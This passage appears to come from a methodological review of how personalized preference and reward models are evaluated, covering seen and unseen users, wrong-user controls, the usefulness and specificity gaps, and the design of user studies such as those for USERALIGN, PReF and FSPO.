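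Copying the most similar user was barely better than the shared model. Chance errors in matching can't fully explain this, because 300 choices are enough to estimate, to within a few percentage points, how often two users agree. More likely, none of the few existing users was similar enough to the new one. GPO's success may not extend to other data, because PersonalLLM is the only one of the three datasets on which it clearly beat the shared model for seen users.

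### Real newcomers

The table compares the gains for simulated and real people. The TL;DR rows use 150 training choices from each seen user, and the PersonalLLM rows use the most diverse set of simulated users.

| Unseen users | Tested by | Shared model | Personal model | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simulated, 13 features (ten choices) | Barreto and colleagues | 62.6% | 70.5% | 7.9 points |
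| Simulated, PersonalLLM | Bose and colleagues | 86.4% | 93.3% | 6.9 points |
| Simulated, PersonalLLM | VRF paper | 90.5% | 95.1% | 4.6 points |
| Real, TL;DR | Bose and colleagues | 64.3% | 66.7% | 2.4 points |
| Real, TL;DR | VRF paper | 60.4% | 62.4% | 2.0 points |
| Real, PRISM | Bose and colleagues | 61.0% | 71.0% | 10.0 points |
| Real, PRISM | VRF paper | 60.2% | 61.6% | 1.4 points |

In five of the seven rows, the gains are about 5 to 8 points on simulated people and about 2 on real ones. The two PRISM rows differ. LoRe's ten-point gain is the largest in the table, although Bose and colleagues adapted it with fewer than four choices per new user. By comparison, Barreto and colleagues' method still did worse than the shared model after five choices from perfectly consistent users.

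The VRF paper also ran LoRe on PRISM, where it scored 59.7% on unseen users, slightly below the shared model's 60.2%. Bose and colleagues trained a single layer on top of a large reward model, while the VRF paper retrained the whole of a much smaller model. That difference may have put LoRe at a disadvantage in the VRF paper, but the shared model's accuracy was almost the same in both papers, while LoRe's differed by 11 points.

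Part of LoRe's original lead may have come from a weak baseline. In Bose and colleagues' PRISM test, the seen users supplied about 2,500 training choices, and the shared model had 4,096 weights to learn from them. With so little data, the result depends heavily on details of the training, and a method can score higher for reasons unrelated to personal taste. Their TL;DR results fit this explanation. When they raised the number of choices per seen user from 100 to 150, the shared model's accuracy on new people rose from 60.0% to 64.3%, while LoRe's rose only from 66.2% to 66.7%. LoRe's lead fell from 6.2 points to 2.4, even though the new people's context sets stayed the same size. Comparing LoRe with a version that gives every user the average weights would show how much of the remaining lead comes from personalization.

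The adaptation curves give some support to LoRe. Its accuracy on unseen users rose steadily with the size of the context set on all three datasets, while that of VPL and PAL hardly changed. VRF's largest lead over PAL on PRISM was 1.9 points, when each new user supplied just one choice. This suggests that starting from other people's preferences matters most when little is known about the new user.

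Zhang and colleagues developed P-GenRM, a model that writes scoring criteria for each prompt, and tested it on real Chatbot Arena users with one to four past choices each. Accuracy was 59.8% with one choice, 64.6% with two, 72.7% with three and 72.5% with four. A shared model scored 67.2% on the same benchmark, so here too the personal model was behind with only one or two choices. The jump at three choices and the lack of any gain from a fourth may not be reliable, since this part of the benchmark has fewer than 300 test pairs. On the larger PRISM part, P-GenRM led the shared model by about two points, or nearly five when it also repeated its evaluations and used similar users' preferences. When the researchers scored answers only by the preferences of eight similar users, accuracy on PRISM fell from 65.3% to 57.7%.

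Zhang and colleagues also report a cold-start test, which uses new users with very little history. Six language models answered questions from LaMP-QA, a collection of personal questions people posted online. Three language models, two of which had also written answers, scored the answers against a rubric for each question. P-GenRM was given three of each user's past interactions and scored the same answers. Its ranking of the six models had an average Spearman correlation of 0.638 with the rubric-based ranking, compared with 0.619 for Qwen3-235B, a much larger general model.

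This result is weak evidence of individual fit. The correlation compares overall rankings of six language models in each of three subject areas, so a reward model could score well by recognising which language models usually write better answers, without learning anything about the users. The lead of 0.019 is also the smallest possible difference in the average, and swapping two neighbouring models in one of the three rankings would be enough to produce it.

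### Why are the gains smaller for real people?

Simulated users fit the models' assumptions. Barreto and colleagues' simulated users score an answer by adding up their likes and dislikes of 13 features. In Bose and colleagues' setup of PersonalLLM, users add up the scores of ten reward models. The personal models tested on these users also assume that a user's score is a weighted sum, so a good result shows that the method can find this structure from limited data, but not that real people's tastes have it. The PersonalLLM pairs are also unusually easy, because each one compares the user's favourite of eight answers with their least favourite.

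Real people are also inconsistent, which makes their preferences harder to infer and their later choices harder to predict. Suppose half of all users prefer brisk letters and half prefer warm ones. If users always choose the style they prefer, one choice reveals a user's type and the model predicts everything else correctly. If they choose the other style 20% of the time, a model that copies the first choice is right in 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68%, of later cases. With three choices, the majority matches the user's type 90% of the time and accuracy rises to 74%. Even a model given each user's true type reaches only 80%, because the choices used for scoring are inconsistent too.

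A third explanation is that real people disagree less than simulated users do. Using PersonalLLM's simulated users, who are perfectly consistent, Bose and colleagues varied how much tastes differed. LoRe's gain on unseen users fell from 6.9 points in the most diverse population to 3.0 in the most uniform. In the VRF paper, the gain fell from 4.6 to 1.8. The TL;DR annotators mostly agree with one another, and a gain of about two points is close to the three to nine points that their disagreements seem to allow. Nobody can make this estimate for PRISM, because its participants rarely judged the same answers.

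Barreto and colleagues expected real users to benefit more from a personal model than simulated users do, because the reward models that simulate users average over many people, which removes some of the differences between them. But averaging also removes each person's inconsistency, so real users should both disagree more with one another and choose less consistently. The results so far suggest that the added inconsistency matters at least as much as the added disagreement. A researcher could check this by reversing a fifth of the simulated users' choices at random and seeing whether the gain falls to the level found for real people.

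Too little data is also part of the problem. TL;DR has thousands of choices per person, but Bose and colleagues could train on only 20 people. PRISM has hundreds of people but only a few choices from each. Community Alignment comes closer to having many of both, but the personal parts of Eldagla and colleagues' model added almost nothing there, so more data alone may not be enough.

### Demographics in place of choices

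A person who has made no choices may still have given their age or country. To test whether these details help, Zhang and colleagues had language models predict PRISM participants' choices with different kinds of information in the prompt.

| Information about the user | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 52.0% | 54.0% |
| None, with instructions to reason first | 52.6% | 54.1% |
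| Demographics | 53.0% | 54.2% |
| Past choices | 56.2% | 57.1% |

Demographics improved accuracy by one point at most, which is within the margin of error, while past choices improved it by three to four. In a separate test on a sample of PRISM, OpenAI's o3 model scored 62.4% without information about the user and 63.3% with details such as age, gender, education, religion and location. With the participants' own descriptions of how an AI should answer, it scored 64.2%. Adding the qualities each participant said they valued and a persona inferred by the model raised this to 66.2%. Zhang and colleagues give no margins of error for this test, so the differences of a point or two between single kinds of information are uncertain.

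Even a large difference between groups is little help in predicting what one member will choose. Suppose 60% of people under 40 prefer the brisk letter and 60% of older people prefer the warm one, with equal numbers in each group and the usual 20% slip rate. Knowing a person's age group raises the best possible accuracy only from 50% to 56%, even though a 20-point gap would be considered substantial in a survey. Knowing the person's own preference raises it to 80%.

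The tests may still underestimate how well demographics predict preferences, because the language models had to rely on what they had already learned about each group. A fairer test would be to train a model on the choices and demographics of some PRISM participants and score it on the others. That model could learn group differences that the language models hadn't, and avoid stereotypes that the data don't support.

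## Does a model fit its own user better than someone else?

The gain from adding PRISM participants' past choices to the prompt could come partly from information that would be much the same in somebody else's choices, so it doesn't by itself show that the model has learned each participant's tastes.

### What else a user's data can teach a model

Suppose a model receives ten labelled pairs from Ana, all about employment law. From these it can learn what kind of answers it will compare, how to write its prediction, and that people asking about the law like answers that cite a statute. It could learn the same things from Ben's pairs on the same subject. The model has learned something about Ana only if her pairs help it predict her choices better than Ben's pairs do.

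Language models can gain accuracy just by learning how people use the available options, as He, Qi and colleagues found in *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026). Their annotators could prefer either answer or call a pair neutral, and they chose neutral for 31% of pairs in one task and 44% in another. Four language models predicted neutral at most 4% of the time without examples, and 10–20% of the time with one to eight of an annotator's own judgments in the prompt. Examples from most annotators would have taught the models that neutral is a common answer.

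Even the formatting of the data can produce a false gain. Eldagla and colleagues found an error in the released code for LoRe, one of the weighted-sum methods. The code wrote each chosen answer as plain text but each rejected answer as a list, with brackets and quotation marks, so a model could recognise the chosen answer by its punctuation. When they corrected the error, LoRe's accuracy fell from about 98% to 59%, no better than the off-the-shelf reward model it builds on. Their correspondence with LoRe's developers indicates that the error affected the published accuracies, which gives strong reason to doubt LoRe's ten-point gain on PRISM's unseen users.

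### Two gaps

Researchers need two comparisons to find out whether a model fits its user:

usefulness gap = accuracy with the user's own data − accuracy of the best shared model

specificity gap = accuracy with the user's own data − accuracy with another user's data

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Personalized Modality Weighting Actually Personalized?*, call these the utility gap and the identifiability gap. Measuring the specificity gap requires a wrong-user control, which gives the model another person's data in place of the user's.

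In this invented example, researchers fit a model to each of three users and score every model on every user's choices.

| | Ana's choices | Ben's choices | Cara's choices |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ana's model | 72% | 60% | 66% |
| Ben's model | 64% | 66% | 62% |
| Cara's model | 70% | 62% | 66% |
| Shared model | 72% | 63% | 66% |

The models average 68% on their own users and 64% on other users, while the shared model averages 67%. The specificity gap is therefore four points, but the usefulness gap is only one. The other three points come from the harm that the wrong person's data does:

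specificity gap = usefulness gap + (accuracy of the shared model − accuracy with another user's data)

A paper that reported only the wrong-user control would make the personal models look four times as beneficial as they are.

Comparisons have to run down the columns, where each model is tested on the same person's choices, because some people are easier to predict than others. Cara's model is more accurate on Ana's choices than on Cara's, but that doesn't mean it fits Ana better, because the shared model is also more accurate on Ana's choices.

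The specificity gap also depends on whose data researchers use as the replacement. Ana and Cara have similar tastes. If each user received the better of the other two models, the other-user average would rise to 66% and the specificity gap would halve.

A personal model can also be useful without being specific to its user. If it learns about the task in general from the extra data, it may outperform the shared model no matter whose data it was trained on. The shared model therefore needs as much training data and as careful tuning as the personal one.

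*Modeling Art Evaluations from Comparative Judgments* (2026) reports this comparison for five people who judged artworks. A model trained on one rater usually predicted other raters' judgments as well as that rater's own, or slightly worse. For the beauty of representational art, one type of model did better across raters (a correlation of 0.39) than within them (0.34). These results suggest that the models probably learned mostly what the raters share, although the paper concludes that taste in art doesn't generalise well from person to person. With only about 140 training examples per rater, the models may have had too little data to learn what is particular to each one.

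### Replacing a history with closer and closer matches

Swapping in another user's history usually changes the topics too, so a fall in accuracy may have little to do with taste. Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues (2026), in *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic*, tested this by making the replacement history more and more similar to the original.

They used LaMP-2, a benchmark in which a model assigns news articles to one of 15 categories. It had 1,605 test articles from 323 users, and the model received six earlier articles from each user. A small trained network compressed these articles into eight vectors and passed them to a language model whose own parameters stayed fixed. After training, the researchers changed only the history:

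- The random replacement was the history of another user, picked by chance.
- The similar replacement came from a user whose articles were close in meaning, as measured by the similarity of their embeddings.
- The composite replacement combined six articles, usually from six different users. Each had the same category as the article it replaced, and together they were close in meaning to the original history.

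They also trained a separate model that never received any history. The table gives averages over three training runs, with differences calculated before rounding.

| History | Accuracy | Fall from the user's own history |
| --- | --- | --- |
| User's own | 79.4% | |
| Composite, matched on category and meaning | 78.4% | 0.9 points |
| Similar user | 75.8% | 3.6 points |
| Random user | 69.2% | 10.1 points |
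| None, in the model trained with histories | 74.5% | 4.8 points |
| None, in the model trained without histories | 77.1% | 2.3 points |

Accuracy falls by 10.1 points when a random user's history replaces the user's own, but using the user's own history raises accuracy by only 2.3 points over the model trained without any. The other 7.9 points are harm from an unsuitable history (the figures don't add up exactly because of rounding).

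The two tests without a history give different results because a model trained with histories learns to depend on them. Removing the history at test time makes it look twice as valuable as it is. User profiles made off-the-shelf reward models perform worse, which Ma and colleagues attribute to the opposite mismatch, since those models had never learned to use profiles.

Most of the effect of a random swap comes from the categories in the history. When Romanova and colleagues supplied only the six category labels, without any article text, the user's own labels beat a random user's by 8.7 points, which is 86% of the gap between the full histories. The user's own history helped only when it included the new article's category. It then raised accuracy by 9.7 points compared with the same model without the history, and otherwise lowered it by 0.7 points. The model wasn't just copying the most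 common label in the history, which would have been right only 43.6% of the time.

The 0.9 points that remain after matching on category and meaning are uncertain. One 95% interval runs from 0.1 to 1.8 points, and another, based only on the variation between the three runs, goes from −0.3 to 2.1.

**Seen and unseen users.** All 323 users also appeared in the training data. A model could therefore match a history to a user from training and predict the categories that person's articles usually belonged to. Predicting each user's most common training category is right 67.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% for always predicting the most common category overall. To measure this effect, the researchers split the users into two halves, trained on one half at a time and tested on both. The table gives the advantage of the user's own history in points, with 95% intervals.

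| Compared with | Seen users | Unseen users |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random user | 11.0 (8.0 to 14.1) | 7.9 (5.4 to 10.4) |
| Similar user | 3.2 (0.9 to 5.7) | 0.65 (−1.1 to 2.2) |
| Matched composite | −0.1 (−1.2 to 1.0) | −0.4 (−1.5 to 0.5) |
| None, in the same model | 3.7 (1.7 to 5.6) | 0.8 (−0.7 to 2.3) |

For unseen users, the random swap still lowers accuracy by 7.9 points, but there is no clear evidence that their own history helps more than a similar user's history or no history. The intervals are wide enough to allow a benefit of about two points. The models were also trained on only half the users, which may have made them worse at using a new person's history.

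A small test on movie tagging gave a similar result. For unseen users, accuracy was 50.0% with their own history, 50.1% with a similar user's, 49.6% with a random user's and 45.1% with none, so whose history was used made little difference. The test used one training run and did not include a model trained without histories, so even the gain over no history may be overstated.

The main experiment predicts categories rather than choices between answers. A news article's category depends mainly on its subject, so personal taste has little effect on it, while a preference for brisk or warm letters could apply to any subject. The results are good evidence that a random swap can mislead, but they reveal little about how much taste a preference model could learn.

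Very close matching can also remove the taste researchers want to measure. If Ana and Cara both like short answers, Cara's data will predict Ana's choices well, and the specificity gap will be small even though the model has learned something true about Ana. A composite of other people's data can even reproduce the user's whole pattern. The closest match may therefore understate what a model has learned about a person, while the random swap tends to overstate it.

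### Replacing one record at a time

In *Less Is Personal*, Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) used both comparisons in training a personal system. Their method, ENOUGH, selects which of a user's past records to put in a language model's prompt and stops when adding more would not be worth the extra length. Each record pairs a situation with what the user did in it, such as an article and the headline the user wrote.

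During training, the method measures how much the selected records raise the log-probability, per token, of what the user actually wrote or chose. It also compares each record with three from other users. These match it in task, subject, relevance to the request and length, and in date where available, but the matching procedure ignores what the other users did. The specificity of a record is

max(0, gain from the user's record) − average of max(0, gain from each replacement)

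If a user's record adds 0.05 and the replacements add 0.03, 0.01 and −0.02, the specificity is 0.05 − 0.013, or about 0.037. ENOUGH gives credit for specificity only if the user's whole set of records is better than no records. Without this condition, a harmful set could earn credit because the replacements were even worse.

After training, Liu and colleagues changed the records and measured the gain over an empty profile.

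| Records in the prompt | Gain in log-probability per token |
| --- | --- |
| User's own | 0.041 |
| Matched records from other users | 0.024 |
| User's own, with the actions shuffled between situations | 0.018 |
| Records from random other users | 0.012 |
| Another user's whole profile | 0.005 |

Matched records from strangers preserve nearly three fifths of the gain, so only 41% of it looks personal. With random users' records as the comparison, about 71% does. The matching was close but covered only 87.5% of the selected records. The rest had no suitable counterparts and may include the most distinctive records, so the personal share could be larger for them.

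Liu and colleagues also asked three annotators to compare ENOUGH's outputs with those of PURPLE, a rival method that always uses five records. The annotators judged 200 headlines and 200 paraphrased tweets. They saw the user's history but not which method had produced each output.

Annotators judged ENOUGH's output more consistent with the user's style in about 61% of comparisons and less consistent in 18%, with ties in the rest. They preferred it overall in 58.7% of comparisons in both tasks. Their agreement was moderate, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.41 to 0.47 (0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement).

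These judgments show that people could notice a difference between the methods, but they measure neither the usefulness gap nor the specificity gap. Both methods used the user's own records, and the annotators saw no output based on a stranger's records or produced without any records. ENOUGH also won 54–56% of comparisons on how faithfully it carried out the task, so some of its advantage may come from general quality. The annotators also had to infer the user's taste from the history, whereas the returning PRISM participants judged assistants trained on their own ratings and assistants trained on pooled ratings.

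### When a swap hurts but personal data doesn't help

A model can depend heavily on having the right user's data and still do worse than a shared one. Zheng and colleagues found a clear case in short-video recommenders, some of which learn how much weight each user gives to different kinds of content, such as images and text. They rebuilt six versions of this idea on the same basic recommender, then compared each with a version that used one set of content weights for everyone. All versions still learned which videos each person liked, so the comparison isolates the benefit of personal content weights.

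Accuracy was measured as how often each version ranked two videos in the order of the user's interest, inferred from how much of each video the user had watched. Using the same weights for all users raised accuracy by 1.9 to 3.6 points on three datasets, compared with ignoring content. No version with personal weights beat these shared weights on every dataset and measure, and the largest gain over them was under 0.9 points.

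One version did 4.64 points worse when each user got someone else's weights, but even with the correct weights it did 0.69 points worse than the common weights. The wrong-user control alone would make this version look highly personal.

This version calculated the content weights from the same user embedding that recorded which videos the person liked. Zheng and colleagues argue that the weights therefore carried information about the user's identity unrelated to a taste for images or text, and that swapping them disrupted the rest of the model. When they gave the weights a separate embedding, swapping lowered performance by 0.02 points instead of 4.64, but the version still performed 0.50 points worse than the common weights. On another dataset, the same change reduced the drop from swapping only from 1.20 points to 0.43, so this explanation may not cover every case.

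The researchers also planted artificial preferences in the data to check that their test could detect personal weights. Detection improved steadily as the preferences grew stronger. They conclude that the real data contain no such preferences at this scale. But on one dataset, the weakest planted preference gave a detection score of only 0.57, where 0.5 is chance, so the test could have missed weak real preferences.

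### Why the swap has to come after training

Zheng and colleagues exchanged users' weights only after training had finished. Suppose a model stores what it learns about each user in a numbered slot. After training, exchanging Ana's and Ben's slots makes the model predict Ana's choices from what it learned about Ben. Exchanging the slots before training would test nothing, because the model would learn Ana's tastes in her new slot and be as accurate as before. Researchers who saw no fall in accuracy might then wrongly conclude that the model had learned nothing personal.

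A model can also use another person's history to identify a user if the two always appear together. Romanova and colleagues trained models with each user's history replaced by that of a similar user, always the same one. Accuracy was 78.9%, almost as high as the 79.4% from training on users' own histories. When the models trained on substitute histories were given the users' own histories, accuracy fell to 76.1%. These models may also have learned something from the content of the substitute histories.

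Drawing a new random history for every training example would avoid this, because no history would identify anyone. But the model would probably learn to ignore the histories, which would make it a shared model. It could be a baseline for the usefulness gap, but not a test of specificity.

Zheng and colleagues exchanged weights only between users with similar levels of activity, since very active and inactive users differ in ways unrelated to content preferences. They averaged the results over five random exchanges. Using 20 exchanges on one dataset changed the gaps by at most 0.11 points.

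### Wrong-user controls on choices between answers

He and colleagues applied the control to human judgments of chatbot answers. Their 32 trained annotators compared answers for helpfulness, harmlessness or both. Each task had 21 annotators, who each made 100 judgments. Language models received one to eight of a person's judgments, sometimes with the person's spoken reasons or a log of their clicks, and predicted that person's judgments on 60 other pairs.

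The researchers supplied the conversations, so an annotator's examples revealed little about which topics interested that person. Differences in topic are therefore a less likely explanation here than in the news experiment.

| Task | Person's own examples | Other people's examples | Specificity gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmlessness | 47.7% | 45.0% | 2.8 points |
| Helpfulness | 51.5% | 47.1% | 4.4 points |

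Guessing among the three possible answers gives 33% accuracy. Both gaps are statistically significant, and the person's own examples did better for 15 of the 21 annotators on harmlessness and 20 of 21 on helpfulness. For harmlessness, the advantage rises from −0.2 points with one example to 4.1 with eight. For helpfulness, it is already 4.0 points with one example and is 4.2 with eight. He and colleagues say that the advantage is negligible with one example and grows with more, as one would expect if the model were learning about the person, but this is true only for harmlessness.

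The usefulness of these examples is less clear. Always predicting a person's most frequent answer did 1.9 points better than the language models on harmlessness and 4.2 points worse on helpfulness, and neither difference is statistically significant. This rule is also tailored to the person, but it ignores the content of the answers being judged. Predicting the majority verdict of the three people who judged each pair would have scored 77–80%, although that figure is somewhat too high because the majority includes the person's own vote. Still, learning what the annotators agreed on would evidently have improved the models' predictions far more than a few personal examples.

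Eldagla and colleagues found no specificity gap on PRISM or Community Alignment. Their model predicted a user's choices about as well with another user's learned preferences as with the user's own. For simulated users with opposed tastes, predictions were 40 points better with the user's own preferences.

To check whether PRISM had too few choices per person, researchers added an artificial preference to its data, giving two groups of users opposite tastes. With 15 pairs per user, models fitted to individuals reached 88% accuracy, compared with 57% for a shared model. The method can therefore find strong, consistent differences from this much data. Real differences between users may be weaker, or the fixed reward model that supplied the features may not represent them in a form the method can use.

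The neutral option may partly explain why He and colleagues found a gap and Eldagla and colleagues did not. Ten annotators completed both of He and colleagues' tasks, and those who often chose neutral in one tended to do so in the other (a correlation of 0.73). A person's examples could show how large a difference between two answers has to be before that person expresses a preference. Eldagla and colleagues used two-way choices, which don't record this habit. He and colleagues also averaged over all the other annotators available for each pair, not just the most similar ones, so their gaps might be smaller if they compared each person with a closer match.

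## How do user studies measure fit?

The tests described so far score a model on existing choices or labels. In a user study, people judge new answers fitted to their own preferences.

Four recent papers report studies of roughly this kind. Two test methods described earlier. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* tests PReF, which fits each user's weights on shared features, and *FSPO* tests a model that reads the user's labelled pairs in its prompt. In *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries*, Pădurean, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2025) tested USERALIGN, which has a person compare answers to a single question until it finds one they like. In *After Talking with 1,000 Personas*, Xuan, Wu and colleagues (2026) built an assistant that offers help without being asked and trained it on the reactions of 1,000 simulated people.

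| Study | Participants | Questions judged by each | Compared with | Win rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PReF | 28 | 15 | GPT-4o | 67% |
| *FSPO* | 50 | 11 | The model before personal training | 68% |
| USERALIGN, food questions, own tastes | 120 | 1 | The same model's default answer | 86% |
| 1,000 personas, storyboards | 34 | 10 | An assistant without personalisation | 62% |

These win rates can't be ranked, because the studies differ in whose tastes participants applied, what they compared, and how much they knew about the test.

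### Whose tastes does the judge apply?

Some studies of personalised text don't ask the person the text was personalised for. Shashidhar, Chinta and colleagues (2024), in *Unsupervised Human Preference Learning*, trained small models to write style rules for particular authors, including Amazon reviewers and managers at the energy company Enron. Human judges saw what the author had written and picked the output closest to it, choosing the personalised output over the large model's unadapted one 84.5% of the time. This measures how well the output imitates the author, but people may well prefer an email that is clearer than the one they would have written. One of the three datasets also treated *The New Yorker* as a single author, although its 1,525 articles were by 401 writers.

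The storyboard study by Xuan and colleagues has a related problem, because the researchers fitted the personalised responses to simulated people, not to the participants who judged them. Participants saw everyday scenes with two possible responses from an assistant and chose the one that felt more appropriate, knowing nothing about the simulated people's preferences. If tastes were purely individual, they should have chosen the personalised response half the time. They chose it 62% of the time, so the extra 12 percentage points must come from tastes they shared with the simulated people, or from the trained assistant being better in general. Participants often complained that a suggestion came too early or too late, which fits either explanation.

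Other studies give participants a persona to act out. Suppose someone who hates chilli gets a card describing a lover of spicy food. They pick the hottest dish in every comparison, then approve the hot dish that the system finds. The system has recovered the description that the researchers wrote, and the participant's own tastes, including their exceptions and half-formed opinions, have barely affected the result. Such a study can show that a method is able to infer a description from choices, but it provides little evidence about whether the method fits the participant.

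Pădurean and colleagues ran their study both ways, so it gives some idea of how much difference a persona makes.

### USERALIGN: finding a favourite in one sitting

For each food question, such as what to cook for dinner, a language model wrote 20 answers, half of them aimed at different interests. For image requests, a model made 40 pictures. USERALIGN scored the candidates as PReF does, by a user's weights on shared features, but took the features from an existing network. It then repeated two steps:

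1. Show the candidate with the highest score under the current best weights, next to the one that could beat it by most under any weights still considered possible.
2. After the user chooses, rule out all weights that would have predicted the opposite choice.

Pădurean and colleagues cite robotics work from 2017 and 2018 that chose the comparisons expected to give the most information about a person's reward function, so that a robot could learn it quickly. Such methods usually need many questions because they allow for mistaken choices. USERALIGN needs fewer because it assumes that people never make mistakes. When a language model played the user on food questions, USERALIGN stopped after 19 comparisons on average, while a version that allowed for mistakes had not stopped by the limit of 199.

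The drawback is that one mistaken choice can permanently rule out the user's true weights. Someone who chooses wrongly 10% of the time has a 65% chance of making at least one mistake in ten comparisons. Pădurean and colleagues argue that people's preferences are clear and stable within a short session about a single question. If no weights fit all the choices, the method uses the weights that fit best.

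The USERALIGN user study recruited 960 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Each person got one question, one way of choosing the comparisons (USERALIGN's or at random), and an instruction either to follow a persona or to choose by their own tastes. With two kinds of content, food and images, this made eight settings of 120 sessions each. After 10 comparisons for food or 20 for images, participants judged both the system's pick and a random candidate from the pool against the default answer, the one the language or image model gives without random sampling.

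| Answer shown | Food, own tastes | Food, persona | Images, own tastes | Images, persona |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| USERALIGN's pick | 85.8% | 89.2% | 82.4% | 90.0% |
| Pick after random comparisons | 76.7% | 78.3% | 79.2% | 81.5% |
| Random candidate | 43.8% | 44.2% | 42.3% | 46.9% |

Win rates are higher with a persona in every column pair, as expected if role-play removes some inconsistency. For USERALIGN the differences are 3.4 and 7.6 points, and with 120 people per setting, either could be due to chance. USERALIGN's lead over random comparisons when people followed their own tastes could also be due to chance. That lead is nine points for food, with a 95% interval from about −1 to 19, and three points for images.

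The lead over a random candidate is about 40 points, so learning from the choices clearly helped, but the system may not have learned anything personal. If one of the 20 dinners appealed to nearly everybody, each participant's choices would have led the system to it. Each domain had only ten questions, so many participants shared a question. The study could have tested directly whether the answers were personal by showing each of these participants the answer the system had picked for someone else with the same question.

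The study is also limited in what it can show about future questions. USERALIGN keeps its current favourite on screen against a series of challengers, so participants may have chosen the final answer several times before they judged it. Ten such comparisons can show someone 11 of the 20 candidates, and a procedure that just kept the winner each time, with no preference model, would find their favourite among those 11. The result is good evidence that a few comparisons can find an answer a person likes, but PReF and FSPO face a harder test because they have to produce answers people like on questions where those people haven't yet judged any answers.

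### Who supplies the questions?

If researchers write the questions, every participant can judge the same ones. The researchers can then measure how much people agree and swap one person's answers for another's. But participants may not care about the questions, and researchers can easily choose topics where tastes differ unusually much or little. *FSPO* used recommendation-style questions on subjects such as travel and avoided questions about values, so its result may not hold for politics or religion.

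In some studies, such as PRISM-X, participants write their own questions, so they judge answers they may actually want. But as with the personal rankings of chatbots, differences between people's judgments may then come from their questions rather than their tastes. Giving every system the same question from the same person solves this problem when comparing systems, but not when comparing people, because each person still asks different questions.

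The wording of a prompt can matter as much as its subject. In *From Feelings to Metrics*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026) rewrote standard programming problems as different kinds of user might ask them. When judging for a beginner, language models preferred GPT-5.1 to the older GPT-4o 9% of the time on the original problems and 94% of the time on the rewritten ones. With neutral rewording, the figure was 8%.

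It is unknown whether people would switch in the same way. Six graduate students checked a small sample of the judgements while applying an assigned persona. They largely agreed with the language models on the original problems, but the eight comparisons with rewritten problems were inconclusive. The rewriting also added context and constraints, so it changed more than tone. Even so, a study that uses somebody else's wording could favour a system the participant wouldn't choose in daily use.

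### What is the personal answer compared with?

As with recorded choices, a personalised system may beat an off-the-shelf one for reasons other than personalisation. In PReF's user study, 28 volunteers each made 15 choices to teach the system their preferences and 15 more to judge it. In the second 15, they chose between an answer from GPT-4o and a version of that answer adapted to them. Starting from the same text helpfully keeps differences in content small. But PReF learned its features from simulated preferences about things such as length and formality. If most volunteers wanted shorter answers than GPT-4o gives, shortening every answer would also have beaten GPT-4o, without using any information about individual volunteers.

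*FSPO* compared its personalized answers with those of two baselines. Participants preferred the personalized answers in 68.2% of comparisons with the original model, and in 72.3% of comparisons with a model trained to imitate the varied answers in the same dataset. The second result makes it less likely that training on that dataset explains the preference. However, neither baseline had learned what people in general prefer.

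In the paper's test on simulated users, a model trained by a standard preference method, without any user's examples in its prompt, beat the original model 72.4% of the time. The comparable version of FSPO beat it 82.6% of the time, so about two thirds of FSPO's margin above 50% was available without personalisation. The human study didn't include the non-personalised model, so its 68% can't be divided in the same way.

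The most informative design would show each participant an answer fitted to them, one from a shared model trained on the same data, and one fitted to another participant. Comparing the first answer with the second and third would measure the usefulness and specificity gaps, respectively. But each extra system gives participants more to read, and they choose less carefully when tired.

### What do participants know, and when do they judge?

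Suppose two answers are equally good, but people pick the one on the left 60% of the time. A study that always puts the personalised answer on the left will report a 60% win rate for it. Randomising the order of the answers brings the win rate back to 50%. *FSPO* and the storyboard study both did this. Randomising the order of the questions similarly keeps fatigue and practice from biasing the results.

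Participants also shouldn't know which system wrote which answer, since they may favour the one that is supposed to suit them. Hiding the stages of the study helps too. PReF's volunteers didn't know that the first 15 choices trained the system and the last 15 tested it. Someone who knew might exaggerate at first to make a preference easy to learn, and then be generous when judging the result. Pădurean and colleagues hid the names of their methods, but the screen headings labelled comparisons "for Training" and then "for Evaluation". Participants who recognised an answer from the training stage could guess that it was the tailored one.

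Participants may be able to tell from an assistant's behaviour that it is adapting during the study. After the storyboards, Xuan and colleagues had the same 34 people go through ten more scenes and give feedback after each. One group's assistant stayed the same, another's adapted after every round, and the third's alternated between adapted and unadapted responses. The researchers described these as different "pre-configured assistant personalities" to keep people from guessing the hypothesis.

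On average, people rated the adapting assistant higher than the unchanging one on all five final questions, including trust and satisfaction, and the alternating one was generally in between. This is closer to a test of fit than the storyboards were, because the assistant learned from the participants themselves. But several people with the unchanging assistant noticed that their ratings seemed to make no difference, so that group's lower satisfaction could reflect annoyance at being ignored. Two of the five questions were only about how much the assistant had changed or adapted. An assistant that adapted to another participant's feedback would be a better control, because it would change just as visibly without fitting the person. The study had about 11 people per group, so it could reliably detect only very large differences, and Xuan and colleagues treat the result as descriptive.

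The time between learning and judging affects what "fit" means. A USERALIGN session took about seven and a half minutes. In a session that short, people remember what they chose and may want to seem consistent, and a passing mood counts as a preference. Counting a passing mood is appropriate when the question is about tonight's dinner. A delay gives a better test of an assistant that will serve someone for months, because only lasting preferences survive it. PRISM-X waited almost two years. After a long delay, however, a poor result may mean either that the model learned badly or that the person has changed.

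### Choosing, ranking, rating and bidding

A choice between two answers is quick and easy to understand, but it doesn't show how strongly the person prefers one. The result also depends on how researchers treat ties. Suppose that in 100 comparisons, people prefer the personalized answer 40 times, prefer the baseline 20 times and have no preference 40 times. The win rate is 67% if researchers drop the ties and 60% if they split them equally. It will also be about 60% if participants have to choose every time and guess when they have no preference.

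Ranking gives several comparisons from a single reading, but misreading one answer affects every comparison that includes it. People also tend to think less about how they order the answers they dislike.

Ratings show how strong a preference is, but people use scales differently. One person's 60 out of 100 may be another's 85, so researchers should compare each person's ratings of different systems. Xuan and colleagues averaged five ratings of each interaction, with the scale reversed for intrusiveness, so someone who gives every item the top mark without reading gets 80% of the maximum.

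A bid, such as the weekly price PRISM-X participants said they would pay, measures the strength of a preference in money, a unit that has meaning outside the study. But bids also depend on income, and people who don't have to pay can name any price.

### Counting people as well as judgements

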